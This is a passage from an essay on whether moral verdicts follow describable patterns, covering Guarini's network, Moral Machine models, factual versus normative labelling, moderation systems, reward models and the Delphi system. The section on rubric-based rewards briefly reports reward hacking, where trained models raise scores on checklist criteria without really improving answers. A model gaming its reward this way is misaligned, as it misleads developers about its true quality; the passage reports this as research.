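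Guarini also allows that some conditions stop a feature from counting at all. If circumstances make it impossible to keep a promise, breaking it may not count against you. He calls a list of conditions surveyable if somebody could use it as a premise in practical reasoning, and his 2010 paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* describes a surveyable standard as one of restricted length and complexity. A weak standard can still guide people when the list of things that strengthen or weaken a feature is unsurveyable, because it specifies only the direction in which the feature counts. But if nobody could survey the conditions that stop the feature from counting, the standard would no longer guide anyone.

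Surveyable standards don't by themselves provide a surveyable rule for verdicts. Someone could know that killing counts against an act and saving lives counts in favour, and still have no short way to work out which outweighs the other. So Guarini's view is compatible with the claim that no short rule separates wrong acts from the rest.

Guarini argues against Dancy mainly by appealing to similarity. If killing to escape a burden contributed to the verdict only as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why the network placed it near some cases and far from others, or how a learner could use old cases to judge new ones. He makes the same point with a case in which a large man stuck in the entrance of a cave traps people inside. In one version they can escape only by killing him, in another by gravely wounding him, and in a third by asking him to exert himself a little. Even someone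 who thinks the killing is permissible will find it more like the wounding than like the request. Guarini explains this by saying that killing still counts against the act even when saving everyone outweighs it.

One particularist answer is that Dancy doesn't hold the indivisible-whole view, since he allows that features count for or against an action by default and that context can reverse this. A network with strong tendencies fits his position quite well. Guarini recognises this, and his objection to Dancy's moderate position is about how we identify the defaults.

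The training may also have favoured contributory standards. Guarini supplied the verdicts, and the ones he discusses need no context reversal. A network with hidden units can also learn reversals, as in the case of lying to a hunter, so different verdicts could have produced a network much more like Dancy's. Guarini also trained the network to classify each case while the phrases were still arriving, because this worked far better than waiting for the end. The network therefore learned from verdicts on incomplete cases, which may have led it to give each phrase its own contribution.

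Finally, a particularist can say that the network never consults a standard. Guarini agrees that any standards are only implicit in the network's weights. Paul Churchland goes further in *Rules*, arguing that lions hunt together and share the kill without language or stated rules, which he considers a case of distributive justice. The particularist's reply protects Dancy's claim that learners can manage without stating principles, although implicit standards are still a pattern.

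Guarini's network has only 57 units and uses one philosopher's verdicts, so it can't settle much about human moral judgment, and he doesn't claim that it does. He suggests that moral learning may require features with strong general tendencies, even though nobody could list all the exceptions. He thinks this position would fall between particularism and the opposing view, but he says his results don't establish it.

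### Twelve million decisions about a car

The Moral Machine is an online game in which players decide whether a self-driving car should stay in its lane and kill one group or swerve and kill another. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analysed 12,478,340 decisions in which the car was empty and both groups were pedestrians.

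Forty-two numbers describe each of these dilemmas. Twenty describe the characters on the left, who may include a girl, a female doctor, a criminal or a dog, and twenty describe those on the right. The other two record which group the car is heading for and the state of the crossing signal. The players had no further facts, so missing features would not explain a classifier doing worse than it should.

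The researchers' simple model gives each type of character a weight and adds up the weights in each group. If L and R are the totals for the left and right groups, the model predicts that players will save the left group with probability

e^L / (e^L + e^R)

When the totals L and R are equal, the probability is 50%, and when L exceeds R by 1, it is about 73%. If every character has the same weight, the model only compares the number of characters in each group, and it predicted 57.1% of the decisions set aside for testing. Giving each of the 20 character types its own weight raised accuracy to 73.2%. Adding one penalty for groups the car must swerve to save, and another for groups crossing illegally, raised it to 76.3%. A neural network with three hidden layers reached 77.4%.

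The network outperformed the simple models only after training on about 100,000 decisions, whereas the simple models were already close to their best with as many decisions as a large laboratory experiment would provide. We would expect this if a sum of weights is nearly the right rule, because a model restricted to sums starts with a suitable inductive bias, while a more flexible model has to learn from the data that sums work.

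Agrawal and his colleagues then looked at the dilemmas on which the network did much better than the simple model. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and it can swerve and kill a cat that is crossing legally. Players saved the woman 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7%, but the simple model predicted only 41.1%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. The researchers concluded that players were also putting humans before animals regardless of the signal. They added this contrast to the simple model, along with five others: old against young, more against fewer, fat against fit, male against female, and high against low status. The model's accuracy rose to 77.1%.

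*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) extended the method to 15,226,477 decisions and tested the models on dilemmas they hadn't seen. It also explains why the simple model was compared with the network instead of with the players' choices. The simple model's largest error came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 players apparently killed four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of players did so, and the network predicted 16.8% for this one. The 99.4% figure is probably noise, and adding a principle to explain it would have made the simple model worse.

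| Model | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A weight for each type of character | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| The same, with penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| The same, with six contrasts | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| Final readable model | – | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 77.4% | 76.8% |
| Always predicting the majority's choice | – | 80.4% |

The last row gives a rough ceiling, since no model can predict both sides of a disagreement. This figure comes from the same decisions it is used to predict, so the real ceiling is probably somewhat lower. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model with only 22 weights therefore captures most of what anyone could predict about these decisions, achieving 25.6 of the 30.4 percentage points of possible improvement over guessing, or 84%.

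The six contrasts closed almost three quarters of the gap between the simple model and the network in the first analysis, but only a third of it in the second. To match the network, the researchers had to split the contrasts into finer ones and combine them with the signal and the direction of the car. The final model has 211 weights, compared with more than 3,000 in the network. A person can read all 211 but couldn't use them all as premises, so the complete model isn't surveyable in Guarini's sense.

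Some of the added weights describe real interactions between features. The preference for humans over animals was much weaker for criminals, and a new experiment confirmed this. Participants chose whether a car heading for a person who was crossing legally should kill a dog instead. 88% saved the person when he was a homeless man, but only 65% did when the person was a criminal.

Another interaction concerns children. When the car was heading for a child who was crossing illegally, about 65% of players saved the child rather than an old person. With one more adult in each group, only about 52% saved the child's group. A sum of weights can't produce this change, because the extra adults add the same amount to both totals. The researchers suggest that players excuse children who don't know better, but not the adults with them. They report that a follow-up experiment largely supported the effect,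 but the percentages in their appendix show the opposite pattern, perhaps because of a labelling mistake. This effect is therefore less certain than the one about criminals.

How short these rules look depends on the terms used to state them. "Humans against animals" is a short phrase, but expressing it with the original 42 numbers requires interactions among at least twenty of them. The researchers also ran an automatic search that started with 1,562 features, made up of the original ones and their combinations in twos and threes, and discarded those that didn't help. It kept 181 features and reached 75.8% accuracy, slightly below the model with six well-chosen contrasts. The network apparently learned the contrasts from large samples, since supplying them as extra inputs improved its accuracy only on small ones.

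However, the game's designers had built the dilemmas around those six contrasts. Players never saw the list and could have ignored the contrasts, so the results are still some evidence of how they judge. But a dilemma designed to set old against young gives a player little else to consider. Nobody in the game has made a promise, given consent or acted from spite, and players choose whom to save without having to call anything cruel or wrong. The results are strong evidence against the claim that no pattern connects descriptions to verdicts, at least for dilemmas like these. They are much weaker evidence about words like "kind", because people who argue that such words follow no descriptive pattern rely on the facts that the game leaves out.

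### One judge at a time

The Moral Machine analyses also pool decisions from millions of people with different standards, which lowers the accuracy a model can reach. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues avoided this in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) by fitting a separate model to each person. Across two studies, their 55 participants repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The first study described each patient by four facts: the number of dependents, the years of life a transplant would add, drinks per day and crimes committed. The second used five, including years on the waiting list.

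A weighted sum predicted 90% of new choices in the first study and 89% in the second, averaged over participants. A neural network predicted 89% and 86%. The researchers' model, which transforms each fact before adding up the results, predicted 90% in both.

Their model requires each fact to always count in the same direction, which rules out context reversal. An extra dependent, for example, could never count in favor of one patient and against another. The network could learn reversals but did no better, which suggests that reversals played little part in these choices. This is weak evidence, though, because a flexible model trained on one person's answers may have too few examples to learn them.

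High accuracy doesn't show that people decide by adding up weights. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study based on interviews about kidney allocation, found that some participants did use a points system, but that other things participants said made linear models "difficult to justify for moral decisions". Some, for instance, cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Cousins and colleagues' model of one participant in the first study counted extra years of life only when the patient had no dependents. It predicted that person's choices 78% of the time, against 76% for a weighted sum. A weighted sum can therefore predict someone's choices quite well while misdescribing how they make them, and the error may show up in only a few cases.

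### Who chose the features

McDowell's outsider has to watch what people do and work out which facts to notice, whereas the classifiers in these experiments received a short list of facts that somebody had already picked out. Guarini acknowledges that he gave his network the features it was expected to use. Some of his phrases also evaluate what they describe. A coder who writes that "innocents" suffered, or that a burden was "imposed", has already made part of the moral judgment.

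In an example from Guarini, one case says that Jack rapes Jill and another that Huey enslaves Dewey. The descriptions share no features, so a network that relies on the stated features has no basis for grouping them. Someone with the concept of autonomy sees that both acts violate it. If the coder adds "violates autonomy" to both descriptions, the network can group them easily, but the coder has supplied the resemblance that an outsider, who lacks the concept, was supposed to find.

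Other researchers choose features explicitly on moral grounds. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues based their advisory program's inputs on the principles of doing good, avoiding harm and respecting patients' autonomy. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, another analysis of the Moral Machine, leaves out social status, gender and fitness because they are irrelevant under the moral theories it compares. This is reasonable if the aim is to see which theory people follow, but selecting features on moral grounds can hide regularities as well as supply them. Players favoured women over men and athletes over large people, so a classifier without those features would miss part of the pattern.

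The features in *Morality is Contextual* depend more directly on the verdicts. Each of 101 participants judged 50 of the 300 scenarios, responding with blame, support or neither. COMETH grouped the scenarios using these responses before its language model chose any features. The features predicted the majority's response about 60% of the time, about twice as often as language models asked directly.

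Even the supposedly neutral facts can contain a judgment. One scenario reads, in full, "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." Its coded features include "armed attacker". If this refers to the stranger, the coding adds a justification that isn't in the scenario.

A fair test of an outsider would separate the choice of features from the verdicts. One group could draw up a long list of facts about human actions without knowing that the study concerned morality. A second group, also unaware of this, could record which facts were present in each case. A third group, the insiders, would then give their verdicts from the same coded descriptions. The first group's human interests would still influence the list, making them more likely to include "somebody cried" than the number of buttons on a shirt, but blinding would prevent anyone from choosing facts to suit a particular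 moral word.

A rule can still be learnable when the list of facts is long. With 1,000 yes-or-no facts, there are about 1.3 billion conjunctions of three conditions. By the same formula and tolerances as before, 240 examples are enough to learn one of them, and about 2,130 are enough to learn a rule that joins ten of them with "or". Irrelevant facts add little to the number of examples needed as long as each part of the rule uses only a few of the relevant ones, although finding the rule could take much more computation.

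Researchers could also train the same classifier twice on the same verdicts, once with the blind list and once with features chosen by people who knew the moral question. If the blind list did about as well, the classifier's accuracy didn't depend on moral understanding in choosing the features. If accuracy was much lower with the blind list, they could add the missing features one at a time and check whether anyone could have picked them out without already knowing what the people who chose them cared about.

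## Factual labels against moral verdicts as training data

The classifiers in those experiments all learned from somebody's verdicts or choices. If we already have a rule, another method seems cheaper and more objective. Annotators report only facts, a classifier learns to recognise those facts, and a line of code applies the rule. To enforce a ban on dehumanising posts, for example, the classifier learns to detect dehumanising speech, and the code labels each post it detects as a violation. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this method gives the same results as asking people directly whether something breaks the rule.

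### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four short codes modelled on real ones. Each code prohibits three features, and an item breaks the code if it has any of them.

| Code | Prohibited features |
|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
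| Dogs in an apartment building | large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comments in an online forum | negative remarks about race, religion, gender or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

They collected 2,000 items for each code, using photographs for the first three and short texts for the fourth. They chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the collections aren't representative samples.

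One group of annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each item, such as whether the dog was large, without knowing about any rule. The researchers counted a violation if an annotator answered yes to at least one question. The other group read the code, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their judgment. Twenty people labelled each item under each condition, which gave 40,000 labels per code and condition. Nobody worked under both conditions for the same code. The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

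The factual answers produced more violations than the direct judgments in all four settings, although the two methods should agree because a violation is just the presence of one of the features. On average, the share of annotators whose answers amounted to "violation" was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, fewer people reported the feature when they were also judging whether there was a violation.

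Balagopalan and colleagues compared the two sets of labels item by item. The labels differed significantly for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, with the other two codes in between. Among meals with at least 20% disagreement in the factual labels, the figure was 63.3%. The result for comments is weak evidence on its own, because the statistical test could flag up to 5% of items by chance even if the two groups judged identically. But with only 20 people in each group, the test can miss large differences, such as 10 people finding a violation in one group and 15 in the other.

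The second group may have answered differently just because they knew more about the situation, so the researchers asked a third group the factual questions and told them the purpose, such as identifying dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". These answers still differed significantly from the direct verdicts in all four settings. For meals and dogs, they didn't differ significantly from the factual answers given without context. For comments, adding context raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

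### The effect on trained networks

The researchers trained an image network, ResNet-50, and a language network, ALBERT, on each kind of label. They tested the networks on new items, using the direct verdicts as the correct answers. In all four settings, the networks trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly classified more items as violations.

The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching ALBERT from factual labels to verdict labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and replacing ALBERT with a larger network, BERT, raised it by 2.1%. Results for comments varied a lot between training runs, however. The tendency to report more violations also appeared when the researchers used a larger existing collection of comments.

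Using the direct verdicts as correct answers favours the networks trained on them. A landlord who wanted the dog code enforced to the letter might prefer a network trained on factual labels. But the direct verdicts are the right standard for McDowell's outsider, who has to predict what insiders will say.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgment is "a holistic process" that we can't neatly divide into predicting facts and applying a rule. This resembles McDowell's claim that we can't always disentangle the factual and evaluative parts of a moral judgment, but their experiment doesn't establish McDowell's claim. Balagopalan says in Zewe's *AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations* (2023), an MIT news article, that the team didn't explicitly test why factual and normative labels differ.

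The researchers suggest a simpler explanation, that people set a stricter threshold when a mistake could harm someone. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a 60% chance that a skirt counts as short. If she is only describing it, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should say "short" whenever the chance is above 50%. Now suppose she is judging a violation and thinks a wrong accusation is k times as bad as a missed violation. She should find a violation only if the chance is above k/(k + 1). With k = 2 the threshold is two thirds, so she finds no violation under the same rule, even though she would describe the same skirt as short. This would explain both the direction of the difference and why it was generally larger for doubtful items.

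People may also be lenient even when they don't doubt the facts. In *Excuse Validation* (2015), Turri and Blouw told participants stories about people who break a rule through no fault of their own. In one, a driver is going 60 miles per hour, but her faulty speedometer reads 55, the speed limit. The analysis included only participants who had correctly answered questions about the facts that made the conduct a breach. Only half of them agreed that the conduct was incorrect in any sense. A second experiment asked whether the person broke the rules, and 56% said yes. When the stories lacked clear excuses, 93 of 95 participants said yes.

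Turri and Blouw think people deny the breach to avoid indirectly blaming someone. This is a more serious problem for computing verdicts from facts, because the participants accepted every fact named in the rule. However, the excuse is also a fact, so if annotators recorded whether a speedometer was broken, a classifier could learn when people make exceptions. It is unclear how much excuses explain about the four codes, since a photograph of a dog gives little evidence of whether anyone is to blame. The annotators who applied those codes reported fewer features as well as fewer violations, whereas Turri and Blouw's participants accepted the facts and changed only the verdict.

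Another possibility is that people apply a rule partly according to its purpose, so they might excuse a large but placid dog. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that language models' judgments about violations depended on both the text of a rule and its purpose, much as people's do.

Many of the features are also vague. A dog can be large for a dog without being too large for an apartment, and "large" in a rule may suggest the second standard. Balagopalan and her colleagues reply that vagueness alone should affect both groups equally, and their third group knew the purpose. But that group didn't know that answering "yes" would exclude the dog, so they may still have used a different standard. Repeating the experiment with precise features, such as whether a skirt ends more than ten centimetres above the knee, would help show whether vagueness or caution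 about blame explains the difference.

Some of the excess may come from combining three answers. If annotators mistakenly answer "yes" to 5% of questions about absent features, three independent questions will produce at least one mistaken "yes", and therefore a false violation, 14.3% of the time, compared with 5% for a single question. This wouldn't explain why people asked for a verdict also reported fewer individual features, unless those who had just found no violation marked the features as absent to be consistent. In a smaller check, asking for the features before the verdict made no significant difference to the verdicts, which is some evidence against a strong effect of this kind.

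### Correcting a shifted threshold

If the two groups differ only in their thresholds, relatively few verdicts should be enough to correct the factual labels. With 20 factual answers per item, there are 22 possible cutoffs, from finding a violation in every item to finding one in none. By the learning-theory formula that allows for mistaken verdicts, about 300 verdicts are enough to choose a cutoff whose error on new items will probably be no more than 10 percentage points higher than on the items used to choose it. For comparison, 40,000 verdicts were collected for each code. Zewe reports that the team wanted to try something similar, training a network on factual labels first and then on a small amount of verdict data.

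This correction works only if both groups rank the items in the same order, from least to most like a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues found that verdicts don't follow consistently from the factual labels, so a single cutoff may not remove the whole gap. But some scatter is unavoidable with only 20 annotators in each group. Even if both groups came from the same population and judged in the same way, their results for an evenly disputed item would differ by 12 or 13 percentage points on average. We would need more annotators per item to know how often the groups really rank items differently.

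### Evaluative labels and evaluative inputs

The four codes are conventional rules, and each has a descriptive shape because it defines a violation by a list of features. (Some of the features, such as "not well groomed", may be slightly evaluative.) So a missing shape can't explain the gap between factual labels and verdicts. If such a gap arises even for a ban on fried food, a similar gap for "cruel" wouldn't be enough to show that cruelty is shapeless.

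Shapelessness predicts that no set of factual labels can replace verdict labels in training. Suppose annotators record any set of non-evaluative facts about acts, and someone writes a rule that computes labels from those facts without using evaluative words. If "cruel" is shapeless, the rule will mislabel some possible acts, however many facts are added. The only exception is a rule made of an endless list of complete descriptions joined by "or", which nobody could write. Balagopalan and her colleagues tested one list of three features and one way of combining them for each code, so their result would be only a small part of the evidence required even if they had tested moral terms instead of codes.

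A learner can need verdicts at the start even when a category has a descriptive shape. An outsider learning which buildings people call "tall" needs examples, unless someone tells her that the word means "above 50 metres". Once she has found the pattern, she can classify new buildings by measuring them, without further verdicts. The shapelessness thesis implies that for "cruel" she could never completely replace verdicts with measurements.

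The claim that a learner needs evaluative *inputs* is different from the claim that it needs evaluative labels, and the problem of morally chosen features concerns inputs. The learner receives labels only for its training cases, but inputs are part of the description of every case, including new ones. "This remark was cruel" is an evaluative label if the learner has to predict it, while "The speaker made a contemptuous remark" is an evaluative input when it is used to describe the case.

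Balagopalan and her colleagues changed the labels and kept the inputs the same. For the three codes that used photographs, both networks received only pixels, with no evaluative description. The network trained on verdicts still predicted new verdicts better than the one trained on facts. So the experiment is evidence that evaluative labels are useful, but not that a learner needs evaluative inputs.

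McDowell's outsider hears the community's verdicts, so she already has evaluative labels, and his doubt is about what else she would need. In a passage Blomberg quotes, Bernard Williams allows that an observer could anticipate the use of a thick word without sharing the values behind it, but says she must grasp its evaluative point in imagination. Blomberg objects that nobody has made clear how this imaginative grasp differs from either accepting the evaluation or having a purely descriptive equivalent. Any claim that a classifier lacks a necessary evaluative input is unclear in the same way. We can test whether a particular input improves the classifier's predictions, but not whether it grasps the evaluative point until someone says what would count as grasping it.

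### Separating the facts from the approval

Philosophers usually use the disentangling argument against the idea that a word like "tactful" consists of a factual part and a favourable evaluation. If we could separate the two, annotators with no interest in tact could label the factual part, and we could add the evaluation afterwards. According to Roberts, the argument defeats only one of three versions of this idea. The versions have different consequences for training data.

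On the simplest version, which she attributes to Hare, some factual description T fits all and only the tactful acts, and people approve of acts because they are T. Annotators could then label T, and a classifier trained on those labels would find the tactful acts without further verdicts. The disentangling argument defeats this version if we grant that an outsider couldn't identify tactful acts without making evaluations.

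On the second version, tactful acts must be T and good because they are T. But whether being T makes an act good depends on context in ways that no manageable set of principles could capture. Roberts finds roughly this view in Simon Blackburn, who imagines people who say "fat" with a sneer. They might not apply the sneering word to Pavarotti, because they admire him too much in other ways. Factual labels for weight would narrow down which people they might sneer at, but we would always need verdicts to know which ones they did.

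On the third version, which comes from Elstein and Hurka, the meaning of "tactful" specifies only a general sort of property, not which particular properties of that sort make acts tactful. A learner would need verdicts to discover the particular properties. Annotators could then record them, and those factual labels would be enough to learn from.

So if a rule written in advance fails to reproduce people's verdicts, that counts against the first version but not the third. To test the third, researchers could fit a rule that predicts verdicts from a long list of facts, then apply it unchanged to new kinds of acts. Persistent failure would count against the third version, though the list might still lack the right facts. Even then, the experiment couldn't decide between Blackburn's view and the view that "tactful" has no separable parts, because on both views we would keep needing verdicts.

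### Moderation and reward models since 2024

Developers of moderation systems still compute verdicts from facts, partly because it makes the rules easy to change. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, had three AI models record facts about images, such as whether they contained real weapons or a medical setting. They took the majority answer for each fact and applied written policies to compute the violations. The same image could therefore be acceptable in medical education and prohibited in a family setting, without anyone labelling it again. People who judged the images without seeing the computed labels agreed with those labels 88% of the time on one set of policies and 90% on another. The disagreements could come from errors by the people or the models, as well as from any difference between judging facts and judging violations.

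In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared written policies with past verdicts more directly. They gave AI models either the rules of the social network Bluesky or examples of earlier moderation decisions, and asked them to judge new posts. They measured performance with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged posts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe posts that the model flags. On 1,000 random posts, the best scores were almost the same, at 0.60 with rules and 0.59 with examples. Human annotators had judged only about 27 of these posts (2.7%) unsafe, so such a small difference means very little.

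When the models received only brief descriptions of the prohibited categories, they flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. With detailed rules that included exceptions, they flagged roughly half as many as before. Balagopalan and her colleagues found a similar excess of violations, but here some of the excess disappeared when the rules became more complete. The comparison isn't a clean test of learning from facts or verdicts, because these models had already learned from a great deal of human writing before they saw the rules or the examples.

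Developers face a similar choice with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce better ones. They can train a reward model on people's overall preferences between answers, or they can score separate criteria and combine the results. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a method that breaks a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions and fits a reward using only the judgments on those propositions as inputs.

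Separate criteria can provide information that an overall verdict leaves out. Suppose answer A is 2 points better than answer B in accuracy but 3 points worse in everything else. A judge who adds up the points will prefer B, and her preference alone won't show that A was more accurate. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes this argument for judging one criterion at a time. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) adds that criterion-based rewards are easier to interpret than overall preference models and less prone to over-optimization, in which a model raises its score without really improving.

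But lists of criteria have a weakness that resembles outrunning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analysed 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts and found that about 90% rewarded an answer for containing something. Listing facts or disclaimers that a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading, bloated or overconfident. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the "contains something" criteria to satisfying 42.5%, while the share they satisfied of criteria about avoiding something fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Overall answer quality didn't rise to match. This doesn't show that good answers are shapeless, since a longer or better list might work, and many of the criteria may themselves be evaluative.

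Some developers therefore use verdicts to choose the criteria. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes criteria that distinguish a preferred answer from a rejected one. A model then compares the two answers again using only those criteria, and the researchers keep the criteria only if this comparison reproduces the original preference. This is close to the procedure that would follow from Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "tactful", which is to use verdicts to identify the facts that matter and then use those facts to judge new cases.

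Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and co-author of the 2023 study, gives a reason to keep collecting verdicts even if such a procedure works. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, she argues that people keep renegotiating their community's norms, so developers can't write them into a system as fixed facts. On her view, an AI system would need continuing feedback from the community to keep up. Her argument applies even to norms that have a descriptive shape, since a dress code can have a clear shape one year and a different one the next.

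## Language models and the moral verdicts in their training text

ALBERT had already learned from Wikipedia articles and thousands of novels when Balagopalan and colleagues used their labels to train it to recognise banned comments. It is an early language model, a network that learns to predict missing or upcoming words in text. Most programs that now judge moral cases also start by learning to predict words. Novels are full of people calling one another cruel, selfish and kind, so these programs learn from an enormous number of moral verdicts before anyone tries to teach them any.

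Suppose a novel contains the sentences "Martin read his sister's diary aloud at her wedding. Everyone agreed it had been cruel." A model that has to predict the last word gets a description of an act and then an insider's verdict on it, just as a classifier does in training. If "cruel" occurs once in every 100,000 words, ten trillion words of text contain 100 million uses of it. People also explain why an act was cruel, make excuses for it, and argue about whether it was cruel or just tactless. They describe acts with evaluative words like "betrayed" and "bullied". A language model therefore gets far more help from insiders than McDowell allowed his outsider.

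Moral verdicts can enter a model's training at three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict ordinary text, including the verdicts in it. Researchers may then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller collection, such as descriptions of acts that people have labelled wrong or acceptable. Companies that build chatbots usually add preference training, in which the model learns to produce the kind of answer that people or other models prefer. If raters prefer a refusal to advice on humiliating a colleague, they convey a moral verdict without writing the word "wrong". When a chatbot judges a case correctly, researchers can't tell from its answer which stage was responsible.

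### The Delphi experiment

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a website where anyone could type in a situation and receive a moral verdict. Delphi labeled "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they built it. They started with a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, that already had extra training on common-sense questions. They then fine-tuned it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgments they assembled from existing datasets.

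| Main sources of the Norm Bank | Judgments | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | everyday situations and rules of thumb |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | social media posts that may be offensive |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | short scenarios with clear-cut verdicts |

Crowdworkers, mostly educated white Americans, supplied the original judgments. The researchers then added rewritten versions of them. For example, they rewrote "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi had to reject. So the 1.7 million items represent fewer than 1.7 million separate human decisions.

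Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in January 2025, just over three years later. It reports that Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers on 92.8% of new items from the Norm Bank. Given no examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 agreed on 60.2%, GPT-3.5 on 79.4% and GPT-4 on 79.5%. The researchers concluded that general training isn't enough and that AI systems need explicit moral teaching.

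Two of their other results suggest that the models had already learned much of what they needed in pretraining. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included a few examples, at most 30. Thirty examples are too few to teach the norms of everyday life, so they probably showed GPT-3 what sort of answer the researchers wanted. Delphi itself reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,700. Learning the gerrymandered category of ten conjunctions to 90% accuracy took about 2,230 examples, even though just 20 yes-or-no features described each act. The Norm Bank covers subjects as different as lawnmowers and funerals, so a learner with no relevant background would be unlikely to reach 86.9% after training on 1,700 sentences.

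Many of the sentences also contain evaluative words, such as "torturing" in "torturing a cat" and "abandoned" in "parents who abandoned you". Delphi therefore had evaluative inputs as well as evaluative labels.

Delphi still made mistakes that hardly any insider would make. Jiang and colleagues report that it called practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It called torturing a cat in secret cruel, but said torturing a cat was okay "if others don't see it". It judged genocide wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* adds that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but disapproved of spending $15 billion.

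The researchers explain the genocide error by saying that Delphi sometimes reverses a correct verdict when someone adds a harmless phrase that usually accompanies good actions. A weighted sum makes the same kind of mistake if it gives "creates jobs" a large positive weight regardless of what creates them. Delphi had evidently learned a regularity that holds in most text, since people rarely discuss job creation and genocide together. We would expect this from a learner that relies on loose generalisations.

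In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) argue that if Delphi can judge unseen situations, it must have learned some general principles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith drew a similar conclusion about people. To find Delphi's principles, Fraser and her colleagues adapted psychologists' questionnaires about morality. Delphi ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, as American liberals tend to do. It endorsed every scenario about treating everyone's welfare equally and rejected every scenario about harming some people for a greater good. The genocide answer conflicts with that last result, although the website had been updated by the time they ran the questionnaires. A model's verdicts can evidently follow a general tendency with gross exceptions, so we shouldn't infer a firm principle from the tendency.

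### Talat and colleagues' objection

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to training models to give moral verdicts at all. The Delphi team called its work descriptive, meaning that it reports what people believe. But Talat and colleagues argue that outputting "it's wrong" is prescriptive, whatever the builders intend.

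Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgments. In a famous contest, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close. That worked because the ox had a weight that someone could check. Moral questions have no answer that can be checked this way, and the majority may be prejudiced, as many Europeans are against Roma. Talat and colleagues think communities work out their ethics through debate and dissent, that a model can't take part in this, and that nobody can hold a model responsible for its verdicts.

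In a revised version of their 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. They say that a further argument would be needed to show that everybody should agree with the most common opinion, and they don't offer one. They also oppose using Delphi to make real decisions.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A survey attributes its results to the people who answered, whereas Delphi's website gave verdicts without attributing them to anyone. But we need only the descriptive reading to ask whether a program can predict insiders' verdicts, and on that reading Talat and colleagues' strongest criticism is that some of Delphi's verdicts aren't moral judgments. Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is health advice. The Norm Bank mixes morality with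 health, etiquette, religion and politics. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions deliberately, citing psychologists who see no coherent boundary between them and morality. As a result, though, the 92.8% measures how well Delphi predicts disapproval of almost any kind, and is much weaker evidence about words like "cruel".

### Moral labels without human labellers

If pretraining supplies most of what a model needs, we should be able to get moral verdicts from the model without human labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (January 2026) tried this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used four models with 7 to 70 billion weights that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned or trained on preferences.

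Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model itself. Each item is a claim that the model can label true or false. The score for a set of labels is the sum, over all items, of

ln P(this label | this item and all the other labelled items)

minus a penalty for contradictions, such as accepting both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the label.

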